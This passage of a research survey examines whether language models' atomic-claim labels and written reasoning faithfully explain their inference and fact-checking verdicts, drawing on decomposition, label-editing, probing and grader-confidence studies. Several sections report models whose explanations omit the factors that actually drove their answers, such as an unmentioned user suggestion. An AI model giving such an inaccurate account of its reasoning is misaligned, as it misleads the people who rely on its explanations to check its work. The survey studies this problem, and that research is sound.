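where Y is the model's answer, c′ is an alternative value of the concept, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They compared each effect with how often the model's explanations presented that concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so it is highest when explanations cite the influential concepts and leave out the others.

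| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score comes from 30 questions, with 50 responses to every version of a question. The uncertainty is too large to rank the models. GPT-3.5's score on the social bias questions, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.00.

In a medical question about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, at 0.32. The model's explanations never mentioned mental state but always mentioned the vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

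One could apply this method to claim labels by treating each claim as a concept and the verdict as the answer. But Matton and colleagues changed only one concept at a time, and they suggest that future work change several together when concepts are correlated. On the lawn mower pair, a model that relied on both conflicts would barely change its answer if only one were removed. The measured effect of each conflict would then be close to zero, so a correct explanation citing both would look unfaithful.

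### Answers to sub-questions

Splitting a question into parts, answering each one and combining the answers is even closer to judging atomic claims. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) examined whether it matters if the model answers the parts in isolation. They used an early version of Claude, so the figures are dated, but few later experiments isolate the parts as carefully.

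The researchers compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote and answered the sub-questions in a single response. In the other, it answered each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then received all the answers in a final query. For instance, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first found the year each band formed.

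| | Step-by-step reasoning | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a mistake added to the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The results cover 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. The model never mentioned the user's suggestion in its reasoning, so the last row shows an influence that was not visible there. Answering sub-questions in one context made the final answer depend more on the written steps but did not reduce the suggestion's influence. Using separate contexts increased that dependence and reduced the suggestion's influence, but lowered accuracy by about four points.

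This supports judging atomic claims in isolation if the labels are then used to reach the verdict. The gain is incomplete because the model that combines the answers also receives the original question and can still answer it directly. Combining the answers with a fixed rule instead would prevent this.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the closest existing experiment to a label edit. One of its four tasks uses 178 claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC. The model receives a claim with one to seven sub-questions and the evidence for each, marks each answer true or false, and decides whether the claim is supported or refuted.

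They then edited the true-or-false answers, presented the edited list as the start of the model's own response, and had the model write only the verdict. They flipped some answers if the originals were correct, to change the verdict that the list implied, and corrected the answers if they were wrong.

| Model | Verdict fits the model's own answers | Verdict fits the edited answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
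| Falcon-3 7B | 87% | 83% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 81% | 74% | 59% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 86% | 57% | 46% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 85% | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 72% | 41% | 31% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 45% | 12% | 10% |
| Average of all 12 models | 70% | 55% | 46% |

Falcon-3 7B and Qwen-3 14B were almost equally consistent before the edit, but Falcon's verdicts followed the edited answers far more often. Consistency alone would have made the two look equally faithful.

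This gap widened when Somov and colleagues trained Qwen-3 8B to prefer verdicts that followed edited answers. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its consistency from 72% to 93%, but the share of claims on which it was consistent both before and after the edit stayed at about 30%.

The prompt may explain some of the failures. It still included the evidence, so a model that did not follow a false answer may have been right to rely on the evidence instead. The 11 models tested without any sub-answers averaged 82% accuracy, so the models could clearly use the evidence directly. The instructions also told the models to base the verdict on the list, but gave only worked examples of how to combine the answers. A prompt for claim labels could state the strict rule in one sentence.

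Somov and colleagues tested the first possibility by telling the models that someone might have altered the list and that the list took priority over the rest of the prompt. They describe the benefit as limited and inconsistent across tasks. But on AVeriTeC, the strongest version of this instruction raised the combined score from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama-3.1 70B. It lowered the score for Qwen-3 8B and 235B. For some models, a good part of the apparent unfaithfulness was a reasonable response to contradictory instructions.

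In another version, the model passed its answers to a program that computed the verdict. On AVeriTeC, this reduced the gap between consistency before the edit and the combined score to three points or less. Somov and colleagues take this as a sign that models mostly have trouble combining the answers. But the program also stops the model from using the evidence to choose its verdict, so the result doesn't show which problem the program solved.

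### Written steps in reasoning models

Current reasoning models write long chains of steps before answering, and some of the later steps have little effect on the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of the final answer after each step. In several families of reasoning models, this probability typically jumped to a stable, high value well before the reasoning ended, often in one step. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance.

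The same measurement would work for claim labels, but early commitment isn't always a bad sign. In the lawn mower list, the contradicted claim about two men comes second, so a model that applied the strict rule could commit to "contradiction" there and write the other four labels without changing its verdict. Commitment before that label would suggest that the model reached its verdict some other way. If the verdict is "entailment", a model applying the rule should not commit until the last label.

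The labels may also influence one another. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a way to check for such influence by deleting an earlier step and having the model regenerate a later one. If the new version means something different, the later step depended on the deleted one. The same test on claim labels would show whether the model judged each claim only against the premise or partly from the labels above it.

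Editing text may exaggerate how much an answer normally depends on a written step, because the model may react differently to altered text than to its own. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with changes inside the network. Their puzzles used invented words, so the model had to follow a chain of facts in the prompt and state each intermediate result. For every step, they prepared a version of the puzzle with a different result for that step and a known final answer.

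In the text test, they replaced the stated result with the alternative and let the model continue. In the internal test, they left the text unchanged but replaced the network's activations (the numbers it computes at each word) with those from the alternative puzzle.

For Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, and changing the model's activations did so in 76.9%. Changing activations at random positions did so in 11.3%. The gap between text edits and targeted activation changes was largest on the easiest puzzles, at 20 points. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, targeted activation changes succeeded on 68% of two-step puzzles but 30% of six-step ones.

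Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating scores from text edits as upper bounds. That is sensible, but the internal test's scores could also be too low, since it changed one layer at a time and sometimes cut the replacement short to fit. In both tests, most written steps mattered. But these puzzles were designed to need several steps, and a model can usually judge a short SNLI hypothesis without writing anything, so claim labels may well matter less.

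### Do the edits create unnatural inputs?

A common objection to these experiments is that edited inputs are unlike anything the model normally receives, so its response to them may reveal little about its usual behaviour. Some of the edits are strange. Atanasova and colleagues inserted words at random, which produced "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes" and a "semi-formal drummer", and they acknowledge that the results can be incoherent.

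One way to deal with unnatural edits is to filter them out. Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate how natural each edited sentence was. Many of the sentences rated in the top 20% still looked highly unnatural, so they kept only the top 5%. Matton and colleagues instead had a model rewrite the whole question to fit the changed concept. The resulting text was usually realistic, with occasional errors.

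The objection applies less to hypothesis edits on atomic claims. "Two men cut grass" and "two people cut grass" are ordinary captions that could have appeared in SNLI. But whether an edit is natural depends on how the hypothesis is split into claims, since removing a claim such as "there is a method of cutting grass" doesn't correspond to any normal edit.

The objection is stronger against label edits, which usually make the model's own text conflict with the premise. Corrections avoid this by replacing a false label with a true one. If unnaturalness were the main reason models ignored edits, they should have followed corrections more often. Somov and colleagues mostly found the opposite, with AVeriTeC the closest to an even balance. This isn't conclusive, because corrections are possible only where the model has already made a mistake, and those cases tend to be harder.

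Changing activations instead of text doesn't avoid the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes interventions that produce the expected answer through computation that the model never uses when it reaches that answer naturally. Researchers can't observe this directly in a real model, so even a successful internal edit leaves some doubt about how the model reaches the answer without it.

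## What does a single claim label leave unexplained?

Even if an experiment showed that a model's verdict depended on its claim labels, the labels would still need explaining. In the lawn mower pair, the claim "There are people cutting grass" is labelled entailment, although the premise describes only a father and daughter riding a mower down a street. The label records the judge's decision about the claim but not how the judge reached it.

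A model could have reached this label in several ways. It might associate "lawn mower" with "cutting grass" because the words often appear together. It might apply the general knowledge that people who ride lawn mowers are usually mowing. Or it might rely on an assumption about this scene, such as that the two people are travelling between lawns along the street.

All three routes give the same label on the original premise, but they would give different labels on other premises. If the father and daughter were polishing the mower in a showroom, word association would still favour entailment, but knowledge about riding mowers would not. If they were riding it in a parade, a model that based its label on the scene would probably switch to neutral, while one that relied on the general rule might not.

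### Shortcuts in the data

A model could also choose the label without using the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues reached the 67% accuracy on SNLI mentioned earlier by training fastText, a simple text classifier, on only the words and neighbouring word pairs in each hypothesis.

To find the clues behind this result, they measured how strongly each word went with each label:

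PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

The fraction is how often the word and label occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. If a third of hypotheses are contradictions and a word appears only in contradictions, the fraction is 3. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports such a case in SNLI, where the phrase "nobody is" always has the contradiction label.

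Entailed hypotheses tended to use generic words, such as "animal" and "outdoors", and to leave out people's gender. Neutral ones often added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". The word "cat" signalled contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs. Length was also a clue, since about half of the hypotheses with five or fewer words were entailments and about half of those with twelve or more were neutral. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the workers picked up some of these habits from the example in their instructions, where two dogs in a field became "animals outdoors".

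By these standards, "There are people cutting grass" looks like an entailment even without the premise, because it has only five words and replaces "men" with "people". Llama 3 8B wrote short, generic claims like this for all kinds of hypotheses, so a model that had learned SNLI's patterns might lean towards labelling them as entailments. This isn't certain, because Huang's models made the opposite mistake and rejected many claims from entailed hypotheses.

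A clue can also be part of a good reason. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" does follow from "dog", so a model that learns the connection has learned something true. They retrained three models of the time and tested them separately on the examples fastText had got right and those it had got wrong. The best model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. It could clearly do more than follow the clues, although the gap suggests that the clues helped it a great deal.

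The same check would be easy to run on single claims:

1. People label a large set of claims against their premises.
2. The researcher divides the claims into training and test sets, keeping all claims about one premise in the same set.
3. A classifier learns to predict the labels from the claims alone.
4. The researcher compares its test accuracy with that of always choosing the most common label, and repeats the process for each decomposer.

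Nobody appears to have published this check. Atomic-SNLI has enough claims for it, but many of its labels depend on a classifier that was itself trained on SNLI, so a high score might only show that the classifier had used the same clues. Huang reports that training claims have an average length of 32 for entailment, 35 for contradiction and 39 for neutral, apparently in characters. The length clue therefore remains, though perhaps mainly because DecModel leaves most hypotheses whole.

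For a prompted language model, the researcher can skip the training and replace the premise with an unrelated one. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports this test on whole hypotheses. Models wrongly output "entail" more often for hypotheses they had separately classified as true from memory. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares this bias to the one in SNLI, except that it comes from the model's original training text rather than the habits of a dataset's writers. The grass claim could easily trigger this bias, because "there are people cutting grass" is literally true on almost any day.

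Removing the premise can't reveal shortcuts that use both texts. *UNMASK* (2026) tested such shortcuts in classifiers trained on MultiNLI and found that the strongest was word overlap, which pushed predictions towards entailment. Sharing more than two words with the premise had an average effect of 15 percentage points. Overlap could explain a correct label on "a man in a wetsuit" when the premise mentions a man in a wetsuit, but it can't explain the label on the grass claim, which shares only the word "are" with the premise.

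### Disagreement between people

People could reasonably give the grass claim any of the three labels. A reader could defend even contradiction by assuming that a caption mentions everything important in the photo, so if the two had been mowing, the caption would probably have mentioned it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations* describes this assumption as typical of datasets built from captions.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) aims to separate reasonable disagreement from mistakes. Four annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI pairs, choosing more than one label if they wished, and wrote a sentence explaining each choice. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

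In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. The annotators were split across all three labels. Two chose neutral because the premise gives only a minimum, and everyone accepted that reasoning. One chose entailment but later rejected that judgement. Another chose contradiction because the price was "5 or 6 cents, not $5", and later rejected that explanation too, although two colleagues thought it made sense.

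The annotators gave an average of 1.76 different labels per pair, or 878 across the 500 pairs. The review removed 129 as errors, which lowered the average to 1.5, but much of the disagreement remained. The pairs came from a collection already known for disagreement, so these figures overstate how often annotators disagree in ordinary data.

Annotators can also agree on a label for different reasons. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts reasons into eight kinds, six based on the text and two on knowledge of the world, and applies them to 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, each with three explanations of the same label. In 61.2% of the pairs, the explanations included more than one kind of reason. In one pair, two people highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

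| Label | Pairs | Pairs with more than one kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 345 | 78% |
| Contradiction | 330 | 57% |
| Neutral | 327 | 48% |

The reasons for entailment varied the most, probably in part because e-SNLI's instructions asked for fuller explanations of that label. The e-SNLI annotators also explained labels they had been given, whereas the *VariErr NLI* annotators explained labels they had chosen themselves.

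The LiTEx categories fit the grass claim well. "A mower is a grass cutter" would be a semantic reason, "mowers cut grass" would be factual knowledge, and "people who ride mowers are usually mowing" would be inferential knowledge. The reason for a neutral label would probably be that the premise doesn't mention grass. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) extends the categories to two more datasets and to annotators who chose different labels. Recording the kind of reason beside each claim label would at least show readers which labels rest on an assumption about the world.

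### Splitting the inference

Atomic claims divide up the hypothesis, but one can also divide up the reasoning that connects it to the premise. Cabrio and Magnini (2014), in *Decomposing Semantic Inferences*, did this by hand for 243 pairs of texts. They listed the linguistic steps involved in each pair, then rewrote the premise once for each step, changing only what that step required. Each rewritten sentence received its own label against the premise.

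In one premise, "Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderon" is cracking down on drug traffickers. The hypothesis is that Calderon is the outgoing president of Mexico.

| Change to the premise | Kind of step | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "new president" becomes "outgoing president" | Opposite meaning | Contradiction |
| "Mexico's new president" becomes "the new president of Mexico" | Change of grammatical form | Entailment |
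| "Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderon" becomes "Felipe Calderon is Mexico's new president" | Apposition turned into a statement | Entailment |

A claim label could show that the conflict is in the word "outgoing", while this table also shows which word "outgoing" conflicts with and the relation between the two.

The 243 pairs produced 486 steps, of which 419 were entailments, 54 contradictions and 13 unknown. The 51 contradictory pairs contained 120 of these steps, so even in those pairs most steps preserved the meaning. But 107 of the 486 steps fell into a general category for inferences from background knowledge. Cabrio and Magnini had no general rule for these and instead used snippets of the texts, such as "vote to prohibit" leading to "prohibit". Their method would isolate the step from riding a mower to cutting grass and put it in the same category, but could not justify it.

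Natural logic makes the steps more precise. It turns one sentence into another by replacing words or phrases, and records how the meanings of the old and new phrases relate as sets. If x is the old phrase and y the new one, three of its seven relations are:

- forward entailment, if x ⊂ y, as with "dog" and "animal";
- alternation, if x and y have no members in common but don't cover everything between them, as with "dog" and "cat";
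- independence, if none of the other six relations holds.

A proof for the grass claim starts from "A father and his daughter are riding a lawn mower" and takes two steps.

| Replacement | Relation | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "a father and his daughter" → "people" | Forward entailment | People are riding a lawn mower. |
| "riding a lawn mower" → "cutting grass" | Forward entailment or independence | People are cutting grass. |

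The first step is valid because a father and daughter are always people. The second is forward entailment only if everyone who rides a mower is cutting grass. Some riders are and some aren't, so strictly the relation is independence and the label should be neutral. Srikanth and Rudinger's label requires forward entailment, so the proof shows that a reader who accepts the label has to assume that everyone riding a mower is cutting grass.

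For the claim about two men, replacing "a father and his daughter" with "two men" is alternation, because no pair of people can be both, so the label is contradiction. The order of the steps can matter too. If x ⊂ y and y has nothing in common with z, then x has nothing in common with z, so forward entailment followed by alternation still gives contradiction. In the opposite order, the two steps don't determine the label. Going from the father and daughter to "two men" and then to "two people" would give neutral, although the direct step to "two people" gives entailment.

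Negation reverses whether a word can safely be replaced with a more general or a more specific one. "People are riding a mower" entails "people are riding a vehicle", but "nobody is riding a vehicle" entails "nobody is riding a mower". This property of the surrounding sentence is called monotonicity, and every step of a proof has to account for it.

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) presents a fact-checker built on these ideas. A neural network pairs each phrase of a claim with a phrase from the evidence and outputs the relation between them. A fixed procedure then derives a verdict from the sequence of relations. In the paper's example, the claim calls something a short story and the evidence calls it a novel. The network outputs "alternation", and the procedure returns the verdict that the evidence refutes the claim.

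The verdict depends only on the relations, so the proof has the same guarantee as the labels in SLR-NLI. However, it does not explain why the network chose each relation, a limitation that Stacey and colleagues acknowledge for their span labels. Krishna and colleagues took many of the relations in the training data from dictionaries and databases. Where these left gaps, they ruled out sequences that led to the wrong verdict and used records of how annotators had altered the claims. Some relations may therefore be in the training data partly because they produce the right answer. A later system, *QA-NatVer* (2023), chooses each relation by having a model answer questions about the two phrases, but those answers also need explaining.

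Entailment trees are better suited to background knowledge because they include it as separate facts. These facts combine into intermediate conclusions, which then combine into the hypothesis. EntailmentBank, a dataset of such trees, is based on school science questions. A tree could explain why New York has its shortest days in December by combining the facts that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter in that hemisphere, then adding that winter days are the shortest.

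A tree for the grass claim would need the fact "people riding lawn mowers are cutting grass" as well as the premise. Readers can easily challenge this fact when it is written out, but they can't see it from the label "entailment" alone. However, a person or model can write a sensible tree for a label that came from word association, so the tree justifies the label without showing where it came from.

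### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for the source of a judgement in a model's activations. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) trained probes, simple classifiers that use only these activations, to predict whether a model treats a sentence as true. They told the model that an SNLI premise was a correct or incorrect description of a picture, then presented the hypothesis. The table gives the average probability that the hypothesis is true for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The probe columns come from the most accurate probe, which was trained on examples with correct premises.

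| Premise | Probe, entailed hypotheses | Probe, contradicted hypotheses | Model's own answer, entailed | Model's own answer, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described as correct | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Described as incorrect | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Absent | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The premise affected the activations, so the model was not judging the hypothesis alone. But calling the premise incorrect barely changed the result, though it should have removed most of the premise's support for an entailed hypothesis. If "four children are playing in some water" is an incorrect description, there is little reason to think the children are wet. The result looks more like association between related sentences than inference. On EntailmentBank, a similar probe did better, and its score for entailed hypotheses fell from 0.92 to 0.60.

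An unrelated premise also shifted the SNLI probe, by about 0.7 times as much as the real premise did. Another probe, trained without premises, was barely affected by them and still reached 63% accuracy, which Schouten and colleagues attribute to clues in SNLI's hypotheses. A probe can therefore learn the same shortcuts as a classifier.

They also tested causation by shifting the activations for EntailmentBank premises from "true" towards "false" in the larger Llama 2 13B. The probe's probability that a hypothesis was true then fell by up to about ten percentage points for entailed hypotheses and rose for contradicted ones. The model's internal estimate of a premise's truth therefore had some influence on its estimate of the hypothesis, but the modest size of the effect suggests that other things mattered too.

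Other studies found similar problems with negation. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, looked for monotonicity in the activations of popular inference models and found little, even in models with high benchmark scores. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2024) changed words and their surrounding sentences and measured the effect on the label. Models with similar accuracy behaved very differently, and some of the biases it confirmed involved ignoring negation. Two models could therefore give the same claim labels but process the text differently.

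There is also evidence that language models use something closer to logic. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) traced the parts of a network that complete syllogisms, arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". It identified these parts with syllogisms written in letters, so that the model could not rely on what the terms meant. The same parts were still necessary for syllogisms about everyday things.

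But content can still influence the answers of a model that has such a mechanism. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models on syllogisms whose conclusions were either true or false in the real world. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, but its conclusion is false. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B recognised all the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false conclusions.

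They then averaged the model's activations when it answered "valid" and subtracted the average for "invalid", which gave a direction for validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using judgements of whether single statements were true. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models, where 1 would mean identical. Directions from two unrelated yes-or-no tasks had similarities to the validity direction of between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in some of the later layers often reversed a model's judgement of validity, and the validity direction could reverse its judgement of plausibility.

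On a scale where 0 means that plausibility has no effect, written reasoning reduced the bias from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. The two directions stayed about as similar as before, so their overlap doesn't by itself determine how biased the answers are. Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias without written reasoning, by adding the difference between the model's average activations on the two tasks. This lowered Qwen2.5-32B's bias to 0.072 and left its accuracy almost unchanged. They describe related work from 2026 by Valentino and colleagues, who derived their correction from the contrast between correct answers and answers biased by content.

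These results may not carry over fully to claim labels. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that plausibility had only a minor effect on simple inference problems and a larger one on syllogisms. The grass claim might be an exception, because it is very plausible and the premise doesn't settle it. The researcher could test this with the correction. If the model called the claim entailed but switched to neutral when the correction reduced the influence of plausibility, the original label would have depended at least partly on how likely the claim sounded.

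## Do claim labels help people and automated checks find errors?

Claim labels can help someone check a model's answer even if the labels played no part in producing it. In the lawn mower pair, the contradiction label on "There are two people who are men" directs a reader to the father and daughter in the premise, however the model reached its verdict. Whether labels help people find errors is therefore a separate question from whether they explain the model, and each needs its own evidence.

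### Rumours with correct, predicted and missing labels

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues tested whether claim labels help a language model judge rumours. They used GPT-3.5 to split 399 rumours, posted on Twitter during five news events, into 1,169 atomic claims. Three doctoral students labelled the claims true, false or unverified, using news articles published within two days of the event. They also marked the smallest set of sentences that justified each label.

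Qwen3-14B then judged whether each rumour was true or false. In some conditions it received all the evidence about the rumour, repeated after every claim. In others, each claim came only with the sentences the students had marked for it. The table gives macro F1, a score that weights true and false rumours equally and is 100 if every verdict is right.

| What the model received | All evidence repeated | Evidence matched to each claim |
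|---|---|---|
| Claims with correct labels | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| Claims with no labels | 58.1 | 54.9 |
| Claims with labels predicted by Qwen3-14B | 43.4 | 59.6 |
| Claims with labels predicted by a smaller trained network | 44.2 | 58.4 |

Without splitting, the model scored 56.4. Splitting clearly helped only when the labels were correct and the evidence was matched, which raised the score by 6.3 points. Correct labels raised the score by almost eight points when the evidence was matched, but by less than one point when it was repeated. Matched evidence without labels scored slightly lower than no splitting, perhaps because short extracts lose context that the full articles provide.

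Predicted labels lowered the score most when the model also received all the evidence after every claim. The score then fell to 13 points below the result without splitting. With matched evidence, it stayed a few points above that result. These figures are uncertain because the results with predicted labels probably cover only about 55 rumours, and one score varied by 12 points between runs.

The result for matched evidence is also optimistic. The students chose each extract to justify a label they had already decided on, so the extracts indicate the right answer. A working system would have to find those sentences without knowing the label. On two other datasets, Akhter and colleagues had neither labels nor matched evidence, and splitting lowered the score from 75.5 to 68.8 on one and from 73.7 to 72.5 on the other. The second difference could be due to chance.

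Qwen's predicted labels would have been a poor guide for a person looking for false claims. Qwen identified 31% of the false claims, and only 28% of the claims it labelled false were actually false. The smaller network labelled claims "unverified" more than twice as often as Qwen did, and Akhter and colleagues argue that such caution limits the damage from labelling errors. Their rumour scores offer little support for this argument, since the scores were nearly the same with either set of labels.

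### A grader's confidence in its own verdict

Companies increasingly use language models as graders that check the output of other models. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, tried to predict when such a grader is wrong from the claim labels it writes. Their grader extracts the claims from a text, marks each one as verified, fabricated or not found in the source, and then gives a verdict, all in a single answer. VERDI is a program that analyses this answer afterwards and calculates a confidence score from several signals:

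- Step-verdict alignment is the share of the grader's intermediate conclusions that point the same way as its verdict.
- Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side.
- Evidence grounding is the share of quotations that really appear in the source, with longer quotations counting for more.
- Surface features are the length of the answer and its numbers of hedging words, negations and quotations.

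A small statistical model, trained on verdicts already known to be right or wrong, combines these signals into a confidence score. Qi and colleagues evaluated the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. VERDI scored 0.72 to 0.91 on three public datasets with GPT-4.1-mini, 0.66 to 0.80 with GPT-5.4-mini, and 0.56 to 0.70 with three Qwen models. GPT-4.1-mini's own probability for its answer was almost useless for telling correct verdicts from wrong ones, because it was above 0.999 for nearly every verdict.

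VERDI also did well on data from the authors' employer, the job site Indeed. On one task, GPT-5.4-mini checked whether details in generated text matched a source document such as a job posting, and got about 77 of 473 verdicts wrong. VERDI flagged 23% of the verdicts, including 88% of the wrong ones. A person reviewing those roughly 108 verdicts would find about 68 errors and miss about ten. These figures are for the best cut-off, so a cut-off fixed in advance might do worse.

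It is less clear that the claim labels deserve the credit. The authors compared the AUROC of different sets of signals:

| Signals | Indeed data, GPT-4.1-mini | Indeed data, GPT-5.4-mini | SummEval (summaries) | FEVER (factual claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.832 | 0.754 | 0.642 | 0.750 |
| Step-verdict alignment alone | 0.698 | 0.628 | 0.562 | 0.529 |
| Surface features alone | 0.843 | 0.717 | 0.629 | 0.690 |

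Counting words predicted errors better than checking whether the steps agreed with the verdict (alignment). Elsewhere the paper gives alignment alone a higher score on SummEval, 0.675, so its value there is uncertain. Qi and colleagues argue that alignment carries over to new kinds of data better than surface features do. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning without a claim-by-claim structure, VERDI did slightly better on SummEval and slightly worse on FEVER, but both differences were small relative to the uncertainty.

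Alignment also measures something different from logical consistency. In the paper's example, a generated text makes three statements about a job candidate. The grader verifies two, finds that the candidate's résumé doesn't mention the third, and concludes that the text is inaccurate. This follows its instructions, since one fabricated claim is enough for a negative verdict. Yet only one of the three steps points towards "inaccurate", so the alignment should be 0.33 (the paper gives 0.67, apparently by mistake). The lawn mower list would also score 0.33, with two contradicted claims out of six, although its labels and verdict fit the strict rule. A low score may only mean that the text mixes good and bad claims, which could make it harder to judge.

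No measure of agreement can detect a grader that is consistently wrong. On FEVER, 59% of errors had an alignment of at least 0.8. This fits the earlier results for GPT-4o on SNLI, where claim labels agreed with about three quarters of the wrong verdicts.

Asking for claim labels may make the verdicts more accurate. On four of Indeed's grading tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by 0.2 to 10 percentage points when it checked claims one by one instead of answering directly. On two others, its measured accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.1% and from 100% to 91.4%. Qi and colleagues attribute these drops to outdated human labels, and they confirmed that 67 labels were outdated. But the drops total about 105 verdicts, so outdated labels probably don't explain all of them.

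A model can also attach a confidence score to each claim instead of to the verdict. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 100 claims from generated biographies, where confidence averaged 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones. The contradicted claims mostly ranked lower, but a reader who saw 0.83 beside a claim would be unlikely to suspect an error. Only five claims were contradicted, so these figures are only illustrative.

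### Criteria judged one at a time or together

Graders often use a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the user to go to the hospital if unconscious". Each criterion gets its own label, much like an atomic claim. A program usually adds up the labels into a score, so this is a computed arrangement.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three language models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts, either with one criterion per query or with the whole rubric at once. They compared 5,003 judgements per model with human labels across nine sets of texts. Accuracy differed significantly between the two methods in only four of 27 comparisons, and each method was more accurate in two of those.

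The individual labels changed much more than the accuracy did. To see how much of this change was random, the authors repeated the whole-rubric queries for about a tenth of the texts.

| Grader | Labels that differed between the two methods | Labels that differed when the same query was repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% |

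Randomness could therefore account for about half or more of the changes, but the method also had its own effect on all three models. The main runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update might also have contributed. Two equally accurate graders can point to different faults in a text, which is a practical problem for someone using the labels to find them.

Using a second model to check the labels may not help much, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities without writing any reasoning. On 84 of the errors that Jev was most confident about, the three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the errors had been independent.

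Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a clearer disadvantage in judging criteria together. They tested two smaller graders, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, on medical and scientific answers. Combining the criteria in one query lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to mark a criterion as met, especially near the beginning and middle of the list. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models.

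They also used a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check whether each grader's written explanation supported its label. The explanation supported the label more often when the grader wrote it after the label, again in seven of eight settings. As with joint answers, such agreement is weak evidence of how the grader decided. A supportive explanation can still help someone check the label if it describes the text correctly, but GPT-OSS-120B did not assess that separately.

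Explaining first didn't generally make the labels more accurate either. The grader that labelled first and explained afterwards was the most accurate in five of the eight settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak grader may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it.

### What people do with labels and evidence

Akhter and colleagues leave open whether claim labels help human fact-checkers or just give them more to read. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured people's skepticism towards the AI, their efforts to verify its answers, or their reliance on them. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but a display could well make people more skeptical without helping them find more errors.

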